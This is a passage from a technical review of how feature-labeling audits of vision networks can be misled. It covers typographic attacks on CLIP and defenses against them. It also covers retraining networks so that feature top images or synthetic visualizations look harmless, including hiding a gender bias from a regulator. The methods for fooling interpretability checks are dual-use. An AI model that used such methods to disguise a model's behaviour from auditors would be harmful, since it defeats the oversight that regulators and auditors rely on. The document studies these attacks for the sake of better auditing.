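*Dyslexify* switches off the attention heads that carry information about text to the class token. It ranks all heads by their attention to text and tries switching them off one at a time, leaving a head off only if that improves accuracy on photographs with misleading words. It stops before accuracy on clean photographs falls by a full percentage point. In the smallest model, it switched off 8 of 144 heads. Across five models, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points on ImageNet photographs with wrong names printed on them.

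Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, removed SAE features instead of heads. They compared each feature's average activation on photographs with and without added text, selected the features that responded more to the text, and added others with similar directions, for a total of 495 out of 49,152. Setting these features to zero raised accuracy from 54 to 79 percent on one collection of sticky-note photographs, but only from 63 to 67 percent on another. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points.

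A newer method finds the heads without needing class names for its images. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) train a separate set of sparse features for each head and look at the images that most strongly activate each feature. These images tend to look alike if the feature detects an object, but may share only similar words, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor", if it detects writing. Heads with many features that detect writing are candidates for removal. A second score directly measures how much a feature's activation depends on patches with text.

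The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five CLIP models. The last three columns show accuracy on collections of photographs with sticky notes. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, learns an extra token to put before each class name and leaves the image network unchanged.

| Defense | Clean ImageNet photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
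| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, image similarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, text score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, image similarity, only when needed | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |

The version in the last row switches off a head only when its output is unusually strong for the image. In the largest model, this reduced the accuracy loss on clean photographs from 2.9 points to 0.4. But it gives less protection, and someone still has to set its threshold using attacked photographs with known classes.

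Blurring the text before CLIP receives the image works at least as well as removing attention heads. Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on each photograph and blurred the text it found. On the ImageNet photographs with printed wrong names, blurring gave higher accuracy than removing heads in all five models, with 68.5 against 66.8 percent in the smallest and 79.6 against 68.8 percent in another. It changed accuracy on clean photographs by less than 0.3 points. Hufe and colleagues object that blurring adds work for every image and explains nothing about the model, but the extra work hardly matters for an auditor with a few thousand top images.

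None of these studies tested an adaptive attack, so the measured gains apply to attackers who don't know about the defense. Hufe and colleagues consider an adaptive attack infeasible because an attacker can't use gradients to decide which word to write. But an attacker can do without gradients, by trying many words, fonts and positions and keeping whatever still works, or by using lettering that the text detector misses.

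The larger drawback for labeling is that a describer that cannot read will mislabel features that detect text. On a standard test of word recognition, removing the heads cut the accuracy of the two smallest models by about 30 points, to 25 and 36 percent. The defense also protects only the class token. LLaVA and similar models also use the lists for the individual patches, so the text can still reach the language model.

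### Adversarial training leaves the weakness in place

Adversarial training does not stop CLIP from relying on written words. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested six versions of CLIP adversarially trained with the FARE and TeCoA methods. On RTA-100, a collection of 1,000 sticky-note photographs, these models averaged 31.6 percent, lower than ordinary CLIP. SigLIP2, a newer model with different training, was the most robust overall.

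This is unsurprising because adversarial training teaches a model to ignore changes that a person can't see, and a handwritten word is easy to see. Jia and colleagues mapped which parts of the image influenced the answer. The maps for the adversarially trained models were smoother than CLIP's but still shifted toward the text.

The finding may not extend to every kind of adversarial training, because all six models were already-trained CLIPs that were given some extra training. Westerhoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which an encoder trained adversarially from an earlier stage made LLaVA more robust to several attacks, including words written in the image. An auditor who adopts a robust encoder should still test it on photographs with text.

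### When a feature gets the label of a word

No published study appears to have added words to the images in a probe set, or removed them, and counted how many feature labels changed. The effect on labels is therefore an inference from classification results.

If an attacker writes "grass" on the dog photographs in a probe set, CLIP may place them near "grass". A target network that never learned from captions is unlikely to recognize the word, so its dog feature should respond much as before. In the hardest case for CLIP-Dissect, the attacker must make CLIP match the 44 highest-ranked pictures to "grass" instead of "dog". Handwriting is less reliable than pixel changes. It misled OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on about 60 percent of the SCAM photographs, so 44 successes would take about 73 notes. Some of those successes would fall on lower-ranked pictures, which count for less in the score, so the attacker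 would need about 48 successes and would have to write on about 80 of the 100 pictures. Fewer would be enough if CLIP's original match to "dog" was weak.

An auditor would probably notice 80 dogs with the same note. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, studied how to avoid this repetition by using a different word on each image. They tried 579 class names on about 31,000 photographs and found that some words misled CLIP far more often than others. A word worked better when its embedding was already close to the image's, and choosing words this way raised the success rate by 21 percent over random choice. Using different words helps an attacker who wants wrong classifications more than one who wants a particular feature label, because a feature's label depends on what its top images have in common. Eighty different words could weaken the support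 for "dog" without providing enough support for any one replacement.

Text added for innocent reasons may be a more common problem than text added to mislead. If many of the horse photographs in a collection come from one ranch and have its name in the corner, the images that most activate a horse feature will contain both horses and the ranch's name. Hufe and colleagues note that X-ray images often contain an "R" to mark the right side. An auditor who checks for tampering will find none in either case.

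A describer that reads perfectly can still make this mistake. SCAM tests whether a model can tell the object from the note, but a describer has to identify what the top images have in common. If most of them contain the word "ranch", mentioning the word describes the images correctly, even when the feature doesn't respond to it. Better vision-language models therefore solve only part of the problem, because the images alone can't show whether the feature responds to the horse or to the writing.

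Some features respond to writing in the image, and a label that mentions text is correct for them. The closest evidence from an actual labeling run is the MILAN study. Deleting the units that the labels linked to misleading text made a classifier more robust, so at least some of those labels must have been right. Blurring all text before labeling would have hidden what these units detect.

Text features are also easy to dismiss as meaningless. Some researchers judge a feature by how similar its top images are. The SAE study of vision-language models did this and gave most original neurons very low scores. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a feature that reliably detects a word could also score low, because the pictures around the word differ.

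### Replacing the text

An auditor can distinguish these cases by editing the text in the top images and measuring the feature's activation and the describer's label separately. The auditor runs each edited image through the target network to get the new activation. The describer labels the same edited images but receives the feature's original activations, so any change in the label comes only from how the describer processes the images.

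The test needs three edited versions of each top image that contains text:

1. The text blurred or painted over.
2. An area of the same size blurred somewhere else, as a control for damage to the picture.
3. The text replaced with an unrelated word in the same size and style.

The table gives invented results for three features that happen to have the same top images, all showing horses and the word "ranch".

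| Top images | Describer's label | Activation, horse feature | Activation, text feature | Activation, "ranch" feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | ranch | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "Ranch" blurred | horse | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Other area blurred | ranch | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| "Ranch" replaced with "taxi" | taxi | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.20 |

The three features differ in their activations, even though the label changes in the same way for all of them. The first feature's activation hardly changes when the word is removed, so "ranch" is the wrong label and "horse" is probably right. The second feature needs some text but not that particular word, and its correct label, "text", never appears in the table. Only the third depends on the word itself, and even its label would be better as "the written word ranch", since "ranch" suggests a picture of a farm. CLIP-Dissect's default list contains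 only single words, so it has no label that makes this distinction.

The control matters because damage to a picture can also lower an activation. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, covering random areas accounted for about a quarter of the drop in similarity. Without the control, an auditor might conclude that a horse feature responds to text when the activation fell because the blur covered part of the horse. Replacing the letters also helps with logos, where blurring removes both the letters and the design. If the activation stays high with different letters in the same design, the feature probably responds to the design.

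A feature like OpenAI's spider neuron needs one more check, because either the picture or the word may be enough to activate it. If an auditor blurs the word "spider" on a photograph of a spider, the neuron's activation might change little, and the auditor would miss its response to text. Showing the target network the word on a plain background would reveal that response. Lin and colleagues used such images to study which words CLIP recognizes, and a program can produce them for thousands of words.

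The procedure requires a modest number of images. For 1,000 features with 100 top images each, three edited versions of each image produce at most 300,000 images, six times the size of ImageNet's validation set. An auditor could first try the procedure on SCAM, which already has matching photographs with blank notes, handwriting and printed words. The main practical weakness is the text detector, because any writing it misses stays in every version and can still decide the label.

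## Can a developer retrain a network so that its features look harmless?

Model manipulation can mislead even an auditor who uses only genuine images. The developer retrains the target network so that its features respond differently but its outputs stay almost the same.

Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*. They fine-tuned trained image classifiers (trained them a little further) until the features had different top images.

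### Two aims that conflict

The training penalty had one part that rose when the network's outputs differed from the original network's, and another that rose when a feature still responded strongly to its old top images.

Changing the features' top images conflicts with preserving the network's outputs because later layers use the information that the features carry. For example, switching off every feature in a layer would remove all response to the old top images, but the network could no longer classify anything.

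Attacking a single feature hardly conflicts with keeping the network accurate. In AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, deleting one channel lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The attack gave one channel entirely new top images and lowered accuracy by 0.04 points. Nanfack and colleagues therefore concentrated on the harder task of attacking every channel in a layer at once.

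A compromise between the two aims is possible partly because a label often depends on only 10 to 100 top images, while ImageNet's training set contains about 1.3 million. A network can treat those few images differently with little effect on its overall accuracy. Later layers also combine many features, and different combinations of activations can lead to the same answer.

### How little has to change

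Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation, shows how much of a feature's behavior an attack has changed. It takes every pair of images and checks whether the feature ranks them in the same order before and after:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

The value is 1 if the ranking is unchanged, about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 if the order is reversed.

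Suppose a feature ranks 1,000 images, which make 499,500 pairs, and an attack moves the top 10 to the bottom and leaves the rest in order. Each of those 10 images now ranks below 990 images that it used to outrank, so 9,900 pairs have switched order. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is (489,600 − 9,900) / 499,500, or about 0.96. A describer that uses the top 10 images would receive 10 new ones, even though 98 percent of the pairs keep their order. In principle, a developer could therefore change a feature's label and leave the feature almost as it was.

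The actual attack changed much more, altering the features' behavior well beyond their top images. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, tau averaged 0.53, so nearly a quarter of the pairs had switched order. Moving top images to the bottom would lower tau that far only if about 136 of the 1,000 images moved. In a comparison run added to the 2024 version of their paper, Nanfack and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet without the penalty on top images, and tau was 0.969.

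### Results by layer

The researchers also used CLIP to measure how much the content of the top images changed. They took the average similarity among a channel's old top images, subtracted the average similarity between the old and new ones, and divided by the old images' average similarity to the top images of other channels. With invented values of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.60, the score is (0.70 − 0.55) / 0.60 = 0.25, where 0 means no change.

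The table shows averages over all channels in a layer. AlexNet's accuracy was about 56.5 percent before the attacks.

| Network and layer | Aim | Content change | Tau | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, layer 5 (last convolutional) | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.001 | 0.969 | 56.5 |
| AlexNet, layer 5 | Remove old top images | 0.249 | 0.530 | 56.2 |
| AlexNet, layer 4 | Remove old top images | 0.205 | 0.548 | 56.2 |
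| AlexNet, layer 3 | Remove old top images | 0.127 | 0.573 | 56.1 |
| AlexNet, layer 2 | Remove old top images | 0.056 | 0.612 | 56.3 |
| AlexNet, layer 1 | Remove old top images | 0.043 | 0.682 | 56.1 |
| AlexNet, layer 5 | Insert goldfish | 0.150 | 0.654 | 56.3 |
| EfficientNet, late layer | Remove old top images | 0.262 | 0.503 | 77.5 |

Every attack on AlexNet reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so an auditor who tested only accuracy would have no reason to suspect an attack.

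Three channels from the last convolutional layer show what these averages can mean:

- Channel 2 had responded most strongly to mosques, a stupa, a teapot and a cocktail shaker. Its new top images showed binoculars, a tripod, a soap dispenser, a beer bottle and a mortarboard. Tau was 0.575.
- Channel 170 went from four peacocks and a bell pepper to three green snakes, a tree frog and a police van. Tau was 0.639.
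- Channel 9 went from mostly terriers to barrels, a space heater and a saltshaker. Tau was 0.072, so its new ranking had almost nothing to do with the old one.

Channel 170 may have changed less than its pictures suggest. A describer might replace "peacock" with "snake", but "green" would fit most of the images before and after retraining.

The attack was much less effective in the early layers. Nanfack and colleagues suggest that this is because there are fewer weights to adjust before these layers, and because the rest of the network depends on their basic filters for edges, colors and textures. The content scores for the first two layers may overstate the change, because the average similarity among the old images appears to count each image's perfect match with itself. Even new pictures of the same thing would then score slightly above 0. Srivastava and colleagues' attack on the probe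 images was also least successful against color and texture labels.

The attack also worked less well on images that the researchers had not used in it. They checked ten randomly chosen channels of the last convolutional layer with ImageNet's validation photographs. Every channel lost at least one of its original top five images, and most lost their top image, but only the channels that had changed most by both measures lost all five. An auditor who collects images independently may therefore still find some of a feature's old top images.

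AlexNet is old and simple, so the researchers repeated the attack on a late layer of EfficientNet, a more modern design. The images and rankings changed slightly more than in AlexNet. The 2024 version of the paper reports similar findings for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

### Goldfish in almost every feature

Removing the old top images does not let the developer choose what replaces them. In a second attack, Nanfack and colleagues tried to give every channel in AlexNet's last convolutional layer the same new top images. They chose 100 photographs of goldfish and penalized the network whenever another training image activated a channel more strongly than the goldfish did.

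After retraining, eight of ten randomly chosen channels had at least one goldfish among their top five images, and goldfish were the most common subject in six. Channel 43 had responded most strongly to dogs, a daisy and corn before retraining. Afterwards, five of its top six images showed goldfish and the other showed a wig.

This attack carried over well to new images. When the researchers checked ten channels with validation photographs, each had a goldfish in its top five, and goldfish were about as common as they had been with the training images. Other pictures that shared some traits with the goldfish also ranked higher. The network had evidently learned something about how goldfish look rather than just memorizing 100 images.

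A layer full of goldfish features would make an auditor suspicious. A developer hiding something would more likely change only a few features and choose a less conspicuous decoy for each. Changing a few features is presumably also easier than changing a whole layer.

### Hiding a gender bias

Nanfack and colleagues also tested whether a developer could make a biased network look fair, a practice called fairwashing. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the same problem with SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a decision. A manipulated model can discriminate while both methods make its decisions look fair.

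In the experiment's scenario, a regulator looks at features' top images to see whether they favor one gender. Only the developer has a large set of pictures with gender annotations. The researchers used about 14,900 annotated pictures of people and kept a quarter for testing.

They selected 200 neurons in AlexNet's second-to-last layer whose MILAN descriptions contained "faces", "skin", "person", "human" or "people". They then fine-tuned the network so that each neuron's average activation and average squared activation became similar for pictures with and without men. Matching only the strongest activations had not worked on new pictures.

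To measure the effect, the researchers counted the women and men in each neuron's top images and divided the smaller count by the larger to get a balance. A neuron with 6 women and 24 men in its top 30 would have a balance of 0.25. After the attack, fewer neurons had a low balance on the test images and more had a high one. For one neuron that the researchers show in detail, the balance almost doubled.

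The network's decisions changed much less. The table gives two gaps between the gender groups, in percentage points, for the three ImageNet classes that describe people. The prediction gap is the difference in how often the network assigns the class to each group. The recognition gap is the difference in how often it recognizes each group's members of the class.

| Class | Prediction gap, before | Prediction gap, after | Recognition gap, before | Recognition gap, after |
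|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball player | 3.38 | 3.14 | 76.92 | 73.07 |
| Bridegroom | 2.67 | 1.90 | 12.34 | 12.34 |
| Scuba diver | 0.28 | 0.24 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

The network still recognized baseball players of one gender far more often than those of the other. This gap shrank only by about as much as one picture would change it in a group of 26, so the test groups were probably small. The prediction gap for bridegrooms fell by only 0.77 points, though this was more than a quarter of its original size. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 56.45 to 56.56 percent. Penalizing changes to the network's outputs was enough to preserve the bias, even though the researchers had not trained the network to stay unfair.

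The layer has 4,096 neurons, so information about gender could still reach the output through the other 3,896. It could also pass through combinations of the 200 altered neurons, because the attack equalized only averages for each neuron separately. The new top images may therefore accurately show that these neurons respond more evenly to men and women, but that isn't enough to conclude that the network treats men and women equally.

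A describer would probably have labeled many of these neurons "people" both before and after the attack. The attack could mislead auditors who look at the pictures themselves or use a describer that mentions gender.

### Did the old function move to another feature?

An attack on one feature may only swap its role with another's. If channel 9 stops responding to terriers but channel 40 starts to, the attack has achieved little, because an auditor who reads all the labels will still find "terrier".

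An attacked channel's old role may move to another channel, which Nanfack and colleagues call the whack-a-mole problem. To test for it, they compared each channel's top images from before the attack with every other channel's top images from after it, and took the highest similarity. They divided this by the highest similarity between the channel's top images and any other channel's before the attack. A ratio well above 1 would suggest that another channel had taken over the old role.

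In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the average score was 0.963 after the attack, compared with 0.999 after ordinary fine-tuning. A second score, based on how the channels rank images, was 0.048 after the attack and 0.058 after ordinary fine-tuning. Neither score is evidence that whole roles moved to other channels.

In one of the most suspicious cases, channel 163's top images after the attack were much like those channel 193 had before it. But channel 90 had been just as similar to channel 193 before the attack (ratio 0.991), so the layer had apparently contained near-duplicates from the start. An auditor might therefore still find the old concept in another channel, even though nothing had moved there.

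The researchers acknowledge that their scores may be imperfect, since confirming them would require a person to look through every channel. The scores also compare channels one at a time, so they would not detect a role that had spread over several. Some spreading seems likely, because AlexNet still classified terriers about as well as before, so the layer must still have carried the necessary information. An SAE might recover that information as a direction that combines several channels, but the study did not test this.

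### Did the feature really change?

The attack may also have changed the features themselves. If channel 9 now responds to barrels and ignores terriers, the label "barrel" is correct, not gamed.

The rank correlations make this objection hard to dismiss. If only the top 10 of 1,000 images had moved, tau would be 0.96, far above the reported 0.53. Channel 9, with a tau of 0.072, may now be a different feature, and its new top images may describe it fairly. Channel 43 is a better candidate for a gamed label. Its top images were nearly all goldfish, but its tau was 0.740, which means 87 percent of image pairs kept their order.

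But tau alone can't show whether a feature's meaning has changed, because it counts pairs of weakly activating images as much as pairs of strongly activating ones. Randomly shuffling the weakest 686 of 1,000 images would also give a tau of about 0.53, even if the strongest 314 kept their ranks. Most people would say such a feature had kept its meaning. Nanfack and colleagues' averages don't show how much of the change was among weakly activating images.

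*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) describes a later attack that changed the natural top images and the synthetic images computed to activate the features at the same time. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the content of the natural top images changed more than in the earlier attack (0.364 against 0.249), but the ranking changed less (tau was 0.746), so this result is closer to a disguise. In the layer before it, tau fell to −0.276, which means most pairs of images had switched order. The researchers interpret this as a likely change in what the channels do.

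In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) object to this later attack because it penalizes only changes to the network's outputs. The activations inside the network can still change, so the attack may alter the feature and not just its explanation. The same criticism applies to the original attack, which uses the same kind of penalty.

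Their own attack, which targets only synthetic images, also penalizes changes to the layer's activations. They check whether a feature has kept its function by measuring the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random picture of the feature's original concept activates it more strongly than a random picture of something else. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

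They also applied this test to the attack from *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, using the output unit for wolf spiders in a ResNet-50. The unit's AUROC remained 1.00, which suggests that it still detected wolf spiders, although the network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1 percent to 69.0 percent or lower. This result is weak evidence about hidden features because a penalty on changed outputs directly protects an output unit but not a channel in the middle of the network.

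AUROC also barely changes when only the very top of the ranking changes. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of each class and 49,950 of other classes. If ten goldfish pictures moved above all the wolf spiders, the AUROC would fall only to 0.9998. An auditor should therefore check the top images as well. If they show goldfish but the AUROC for the old concept is still close to 1, the label "goldfish" is misleading. If the AUROC has fallen to about 0.5, the feature has lost its old function and needs a new label. But the auditor must already suspect what the old concept was, or look at images from the rest of the activation range to find it.

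### Would the labels change?

Nanfack and colleagues reported no labels for the manipulated networks. They mention MILAN and CLIP-Dissect as tools an auditor might use, but they used MILAN only to select neurons for the gender experiment. They measured images, rankings and CLIP embeddings. Srivastava and colleagues counted changed labels, but they altered the probe images, not the network. No later study appears to have relabeled a network after the kind of attack Nanfack and colleagues used.

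The closest result comes from retraining that was not meant to deceive. *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning* (2024) describes a case where engineers want a classifier to recognize tigers by the animal and not by the background. The researchers fine-tuned the network GoogLeNet on 100 generated tiger pictures and searched again for the visual concepts behind its decisions. They found new concepts, such as whiskers, and the tiger's colors had become more important. An automated explanation can therefore change after a little retraining, but this method explains decisions about a class and does not label individual features.

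Labels would very probably change in the goldfish experiment, since MILAN is unlikely to mention dogs or daisies when most of the top images show goldfish. The effect on CLIP-Dissect is less certain. CLIP-Dissect uses more top images, usually from a different collection than the developer's training images, and the attack that only removed old top images was less thorough on new photographs.

The content scores can't show whether a channel's label would change. In the goldfish experiment, the top six images for channel 170 went from mostly peacocks to five goldfish and one peacock. A describer would almost certainly have changed the label, but the content score was only 0.070, less than half the layer's average. In other channels, a high score could come from a change in scenery or style that doesn't affect the label.

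To measure the labels directly, a researcher would need three versions of one network: the original, one with ordinary fine-tuning and one with the attack. The researcher would label all three with the same describer and probe set, then count how many labels differ from the original's. The version with ordinary fine-tuning serves as a control because labels are unstable even without an attack, as Yan and colleagues' resampling test showed. The researcher would then test each new label on fresh photographs to see whether the feature had changed or its label had become wrong.

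An auditor who has the original network, which is realistic when a developer starts from a public model, could also look for manipulation by comparing how the two versions rank images. A drop in tau to 0.53 would be easy to distinguish from the 0.969 after ordinary fine-tuning. But the ordinary fine-tuning in that experiment used the same images and the same target outputs, and legitimate retraining for a new purpose could change the rankings much more. If a developer managed to move only the top 10 of every 1,000 images, tau would still be 0.96, almost the same as after ordinary fine-tuning.

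## Do synthetic images give a more trustworthy picture?

Feature visualization requires no probe set, so there are no photographs to tamper with or leave out. A program adjusts an image of random noise until it strongly activates the feature. An auditor can look at the synthetic image or give it to a describer in place of the top images. But a developer who alters the target network can also control what these images show, in some cases without measurably changing how the network handles photographs.

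### Climbing from noise

If f(x) is the feature's activation on an image x, each step of the search replaces x with

x + ε·∇f(x)

The gradient ∇f(x) gives how quickly the activation rises as each pixel value increases, and ε sets the step size. The search usually runs for hundreds or thousands of steps. An attacker who perturbs a photograph uses the same calculation, but this search doesn't have to keep the image close to its starting point.

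Adjusting single pixels to activate a feature tends to produce fine, noisy patterns that nobody can interpret. Most programs therefore adjust broad wave patterns instead. They also shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, which favors patterns that still activate the feature afterward.

Synthetic images can, in principle, separate what activates a feature from what merely appears alongside it. If a feature responds to grass and its top photographs all show cows in meadows, the synthetic image should show grass without cows. But synthetic images are harder to interpret than photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) cites two experiments in which people predicted a unit's responses better from its top photographs than from its synthetic images.

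Nothing in the search keeps the image realistic, so the search passes through images that don't look like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier on 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from different stages of such searches. The classifier distinguished photographs from search images with 99.49 percent accuracy, even though the test's search images came from units not used in training. A network can therefore contain a part that detects when someone is running feature visualization.

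### Networks built to show the Mona Lisa

Geirhos and colleagues used this difference to build what they call a fooling circuit. Suppose unit F detects feathers and unit D detects donuts. The small classifier supplies a number z, which is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a search. A new unit A takes the place of F and computes

A = max(0, D − k·z) + max(0, F + k·z − k)

where k is a constant at least as large as any activation of D or F. In an invented example, k is 100 and a photograph of a feather gives D = 1 and F = 8. Because z is 1, the first part is max(0, 1 − 100) = 0 and the second is max(0, 8 + 100 − 100) = 8, so A responds just as F would. During a search z is 0, the second part is zero, and A equals D. The search therefore produces a donut, although the unit detects feathers in photographs.

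The researchers did this for every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1. They could replace each unit's synthetic image with that of another unit, or with an arbitrary picture such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent, because the small classifier occasionally mistook a photograph for a search image.

Their second method needs no classifier. Searches usually produce much higher activations than photographs do, so the researchers added filters that stay at zero until the activation exceeds anything a photograph produces. With these "silent units", all 512 channels in one layer of a ResNet-50 had nearly the same synthetic image. Accuracy did not change, and the network gave the same answers as the original on all 15,878 photographs from two other collections.

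Some countermeasures failed. Silent units still produced the false image when the search started from a photograph instead of noise, and turning off the random shifts and rotations did not help the search get past the classifier in the fooling circuit. Silent units also worked in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, where accuracy fell from 63.9 to 63.8 percent.

However, both methods add parts to the network. Bareeva and colleagues point out that anyone who can run feature visualization has the network's weights and can inspect its structure. Additions to a standard design such as ResNet-50 would stand out. Geirhos and colleagues present their methods mainly as a proof of concept. They did not run a describer on the false images, but a describer shown only a picture of a donut would presumably write "donut". That label would count as gamed here, because the unit still responds to feathers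 in ordinary photographs.

### Do ordinary networks have the same problem?

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an Inception-V1 that nobody had altered. They computed synthetic images for units in the last layer, each of which stands for a known class, and ran these images through the network. In every layer, they compared the resulting activations with those for photographs of the same class. They rescaled the similarity so that 0 is the typical value for photographs of different classes and 1 is the typical value for photographs of the same class:

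(similarity to synthetic image − similarity between classes) / (similarity within class − similarity between classes)

With invented values of 0.22, 0.20 and 0.30, the result is 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2.

In the first two-thirds of the layers, the result was close to 0, meaning that the activations for a synthetic image of a cat were about as similar to those for a photograph of a cat as the activations for a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third of the network.

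To check whether any unusual picture would do as badly, the researchers repeated the comparison with photographs of things that are not among the ImageNet classes. Two such photographs of the same thing still produced much more similar activations than a synthetic image and a photograph did, except in the last few layers.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence is good for this network's middle layers, but it comes from only ten classes, with ten synthetic images each. The evidence also doesn't show that labels based on synthetic images would be wrong. The network may process a synthetic cat with strange colors and textures in an unusual way, but the image may still look enough like a cat for a describer to write "cat".

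An image that passes the test may not be reliable either. If a feature detects grass but its synthetic image shows a realistic cow on grass, the image would activate the network much as a photograph does, but the label "cow" would still be wrong. The researchers recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

A better search would not remove the basic difficulty, according to a theorem in the same paper. In the theorem, an auditor receives perfect visualizations, meaning the inputs with the highest and lowest possible activations, along with those two activation values, and must predict the feature's activation on other inputs.

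A simple case shows why this can fail. Suppose each input is a single number between 0 and 1. The search reports that the activation is lowest, at 0, for the input 0.2 and highest, at 1, for the input 0.8. Two very different features fit this report:

- The first has an activation of 0 for all inputs up to 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.8 and stays there.
- The second has an activation of 0 up to 0.2, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.5 and stays there.

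For the input 0.5, the first feature's activation is 0 and the second's is 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The auditor would do just as well by always guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations.

The theorem generalizes this example. For any feature and any method of predicting activations from visualizations, there is another feature with the same visualizations for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range of activations on at least one input. This holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions that only rise or only fall. For convex functions, which curve only upward, the guaranteed error is at least a quarter of the range. In most of these cases, the auditor can't be sure whether a given activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Perfect prediction is guaranteed only for very simple functions,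 such as a straight-line function of one input.

The theorem is about the largest error on any possible input, including images that would never occur in use, and it assumes that the auditor knows nothing else about the feature. It doesn't show whether ordinary training often produces features with misleading visualizations, a question Geirhos and colleagues leave open. In one experiment they cite, people who looked at a unit's visualizations could tell better than chance which of two photographs activated it strongly, but the task was fairly easy because one photograph had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one.

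The researchers also found weak evidence that simpler units are easier to interpret. Among 84 units, people tended to score higher on those where the search changed direction less in its first steps (rank correlation of −0.36). A second measure of simplicity, based on the whole search, showed no such relationship.

Geirhos and colleagues note that the theorem's argument also applies to the dataset images that activate a feature most strongly, so the theorem is no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images. The argument applies to any explanation based only on a feature's extremes. This is consistent with Oikarinen and Weng's finding that a neuron's highest activations account for little of its effect on the network.

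### Retraining only where the search passes

A developer can also falsify synthetic images without adding any parts to the network. Standard visualization programs all start from similar noise, so the developer knows roughly where a search will begin. Bareeva and colleagues' attack, Gradient Slingshots, retrains the network on inputs between that noise and a target picture to make the gradient point toward the target. If each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, only 0.9⁵⁰ of the original distance, or about 0.5 percent, remains after 50 steps.

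The training also penalizes changes to the layer's activations on real images, so that the network behaves as before outside the corridor. For large datasets such as ImageNet, a sample of 0.1 to 10 percent of the images was enough for this. The mathematical guarantee covers only a plain search without random shifts and rotations, but several of the experiments included them.

The researchers tested the attack on output units, whose true meaning is known. They used CLIP to compare the synthetic images with two short descriptions, one of the unit's true class and one of the target picture. No study of manipulated synthetic images came closer to measuring a changed label.

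| Network | True class | Target picture | Accuracy (%), before and after | Similarity to true text, before and after | Similarity to target text, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for digits | Zero | Cross | 99.7, 99.0 | 0.27, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.32 |
| VGG-9 | Cat | The word "fake" | 86.3, 85.2 | 0.29, 0.24 | 0.24, 0.24 |
| ResNet-18 | Gondola | Combine harvester | 71.9, 71.4 | 0.25, 0.24 | 0.21, 0.25 |
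| ResNet-50 | Wolf spider | Dalmatian | 76.1, 75.1 | 0.29, 0.23 | 0.23, 0.31 |
| ViT-L/32 | Broccoli | Sea lions on rocks | 77.0, 76.1 | 0.28, 0.25 | 0.23, 0.29 |

The result is clearest for ResNet-50. A describer choosing between only the two texts would have picked "wolf spider" before the attack and "Dalmatian" after it. A describer with thousands of words to choose from might have picked something else.

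The similarities are unreliable for the two smallest networks. VGG-9 reproduced the target picture almost perfectly, but the similarity to the picture's description did not rise. The synthetic image from the digit network was closer to "cross" than to "zero" even before the attack. CLIP apparently works poorly on images as small as these, which are 28 or 32 pixels wide.

The larger networks reproduced parts of the target. The ResNet-50 image had the Dalmatian's eyes, its spotted fur and the green of its tennis ball, but not their arrangement. The vision transformer ViT-L/32 reproduced the arrangement more faithfully, with shapes like sea lions in a rocky scene. Putting more weight on the false image did not always help. One such setting for ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to 66.6 percent without bringing the image any closer to the description of a Dalmatian.

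Larger networks may be easier to manipulate. Bareeva and colleagues attacked 16 versions of a VGG network that differed in depth and width. The smallest lost 51 percentage points of accuracy, while the four widest lost between 2 and 5 and reproduced the target more closely. A developer could also use the attack to hide just one feature. It worked on each of the first ten output units of ResNet-50, and attacking the wolf spider unit barely changed the synthetic images of the other units the researchers checked.

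### A rifle feature that shows a penguin

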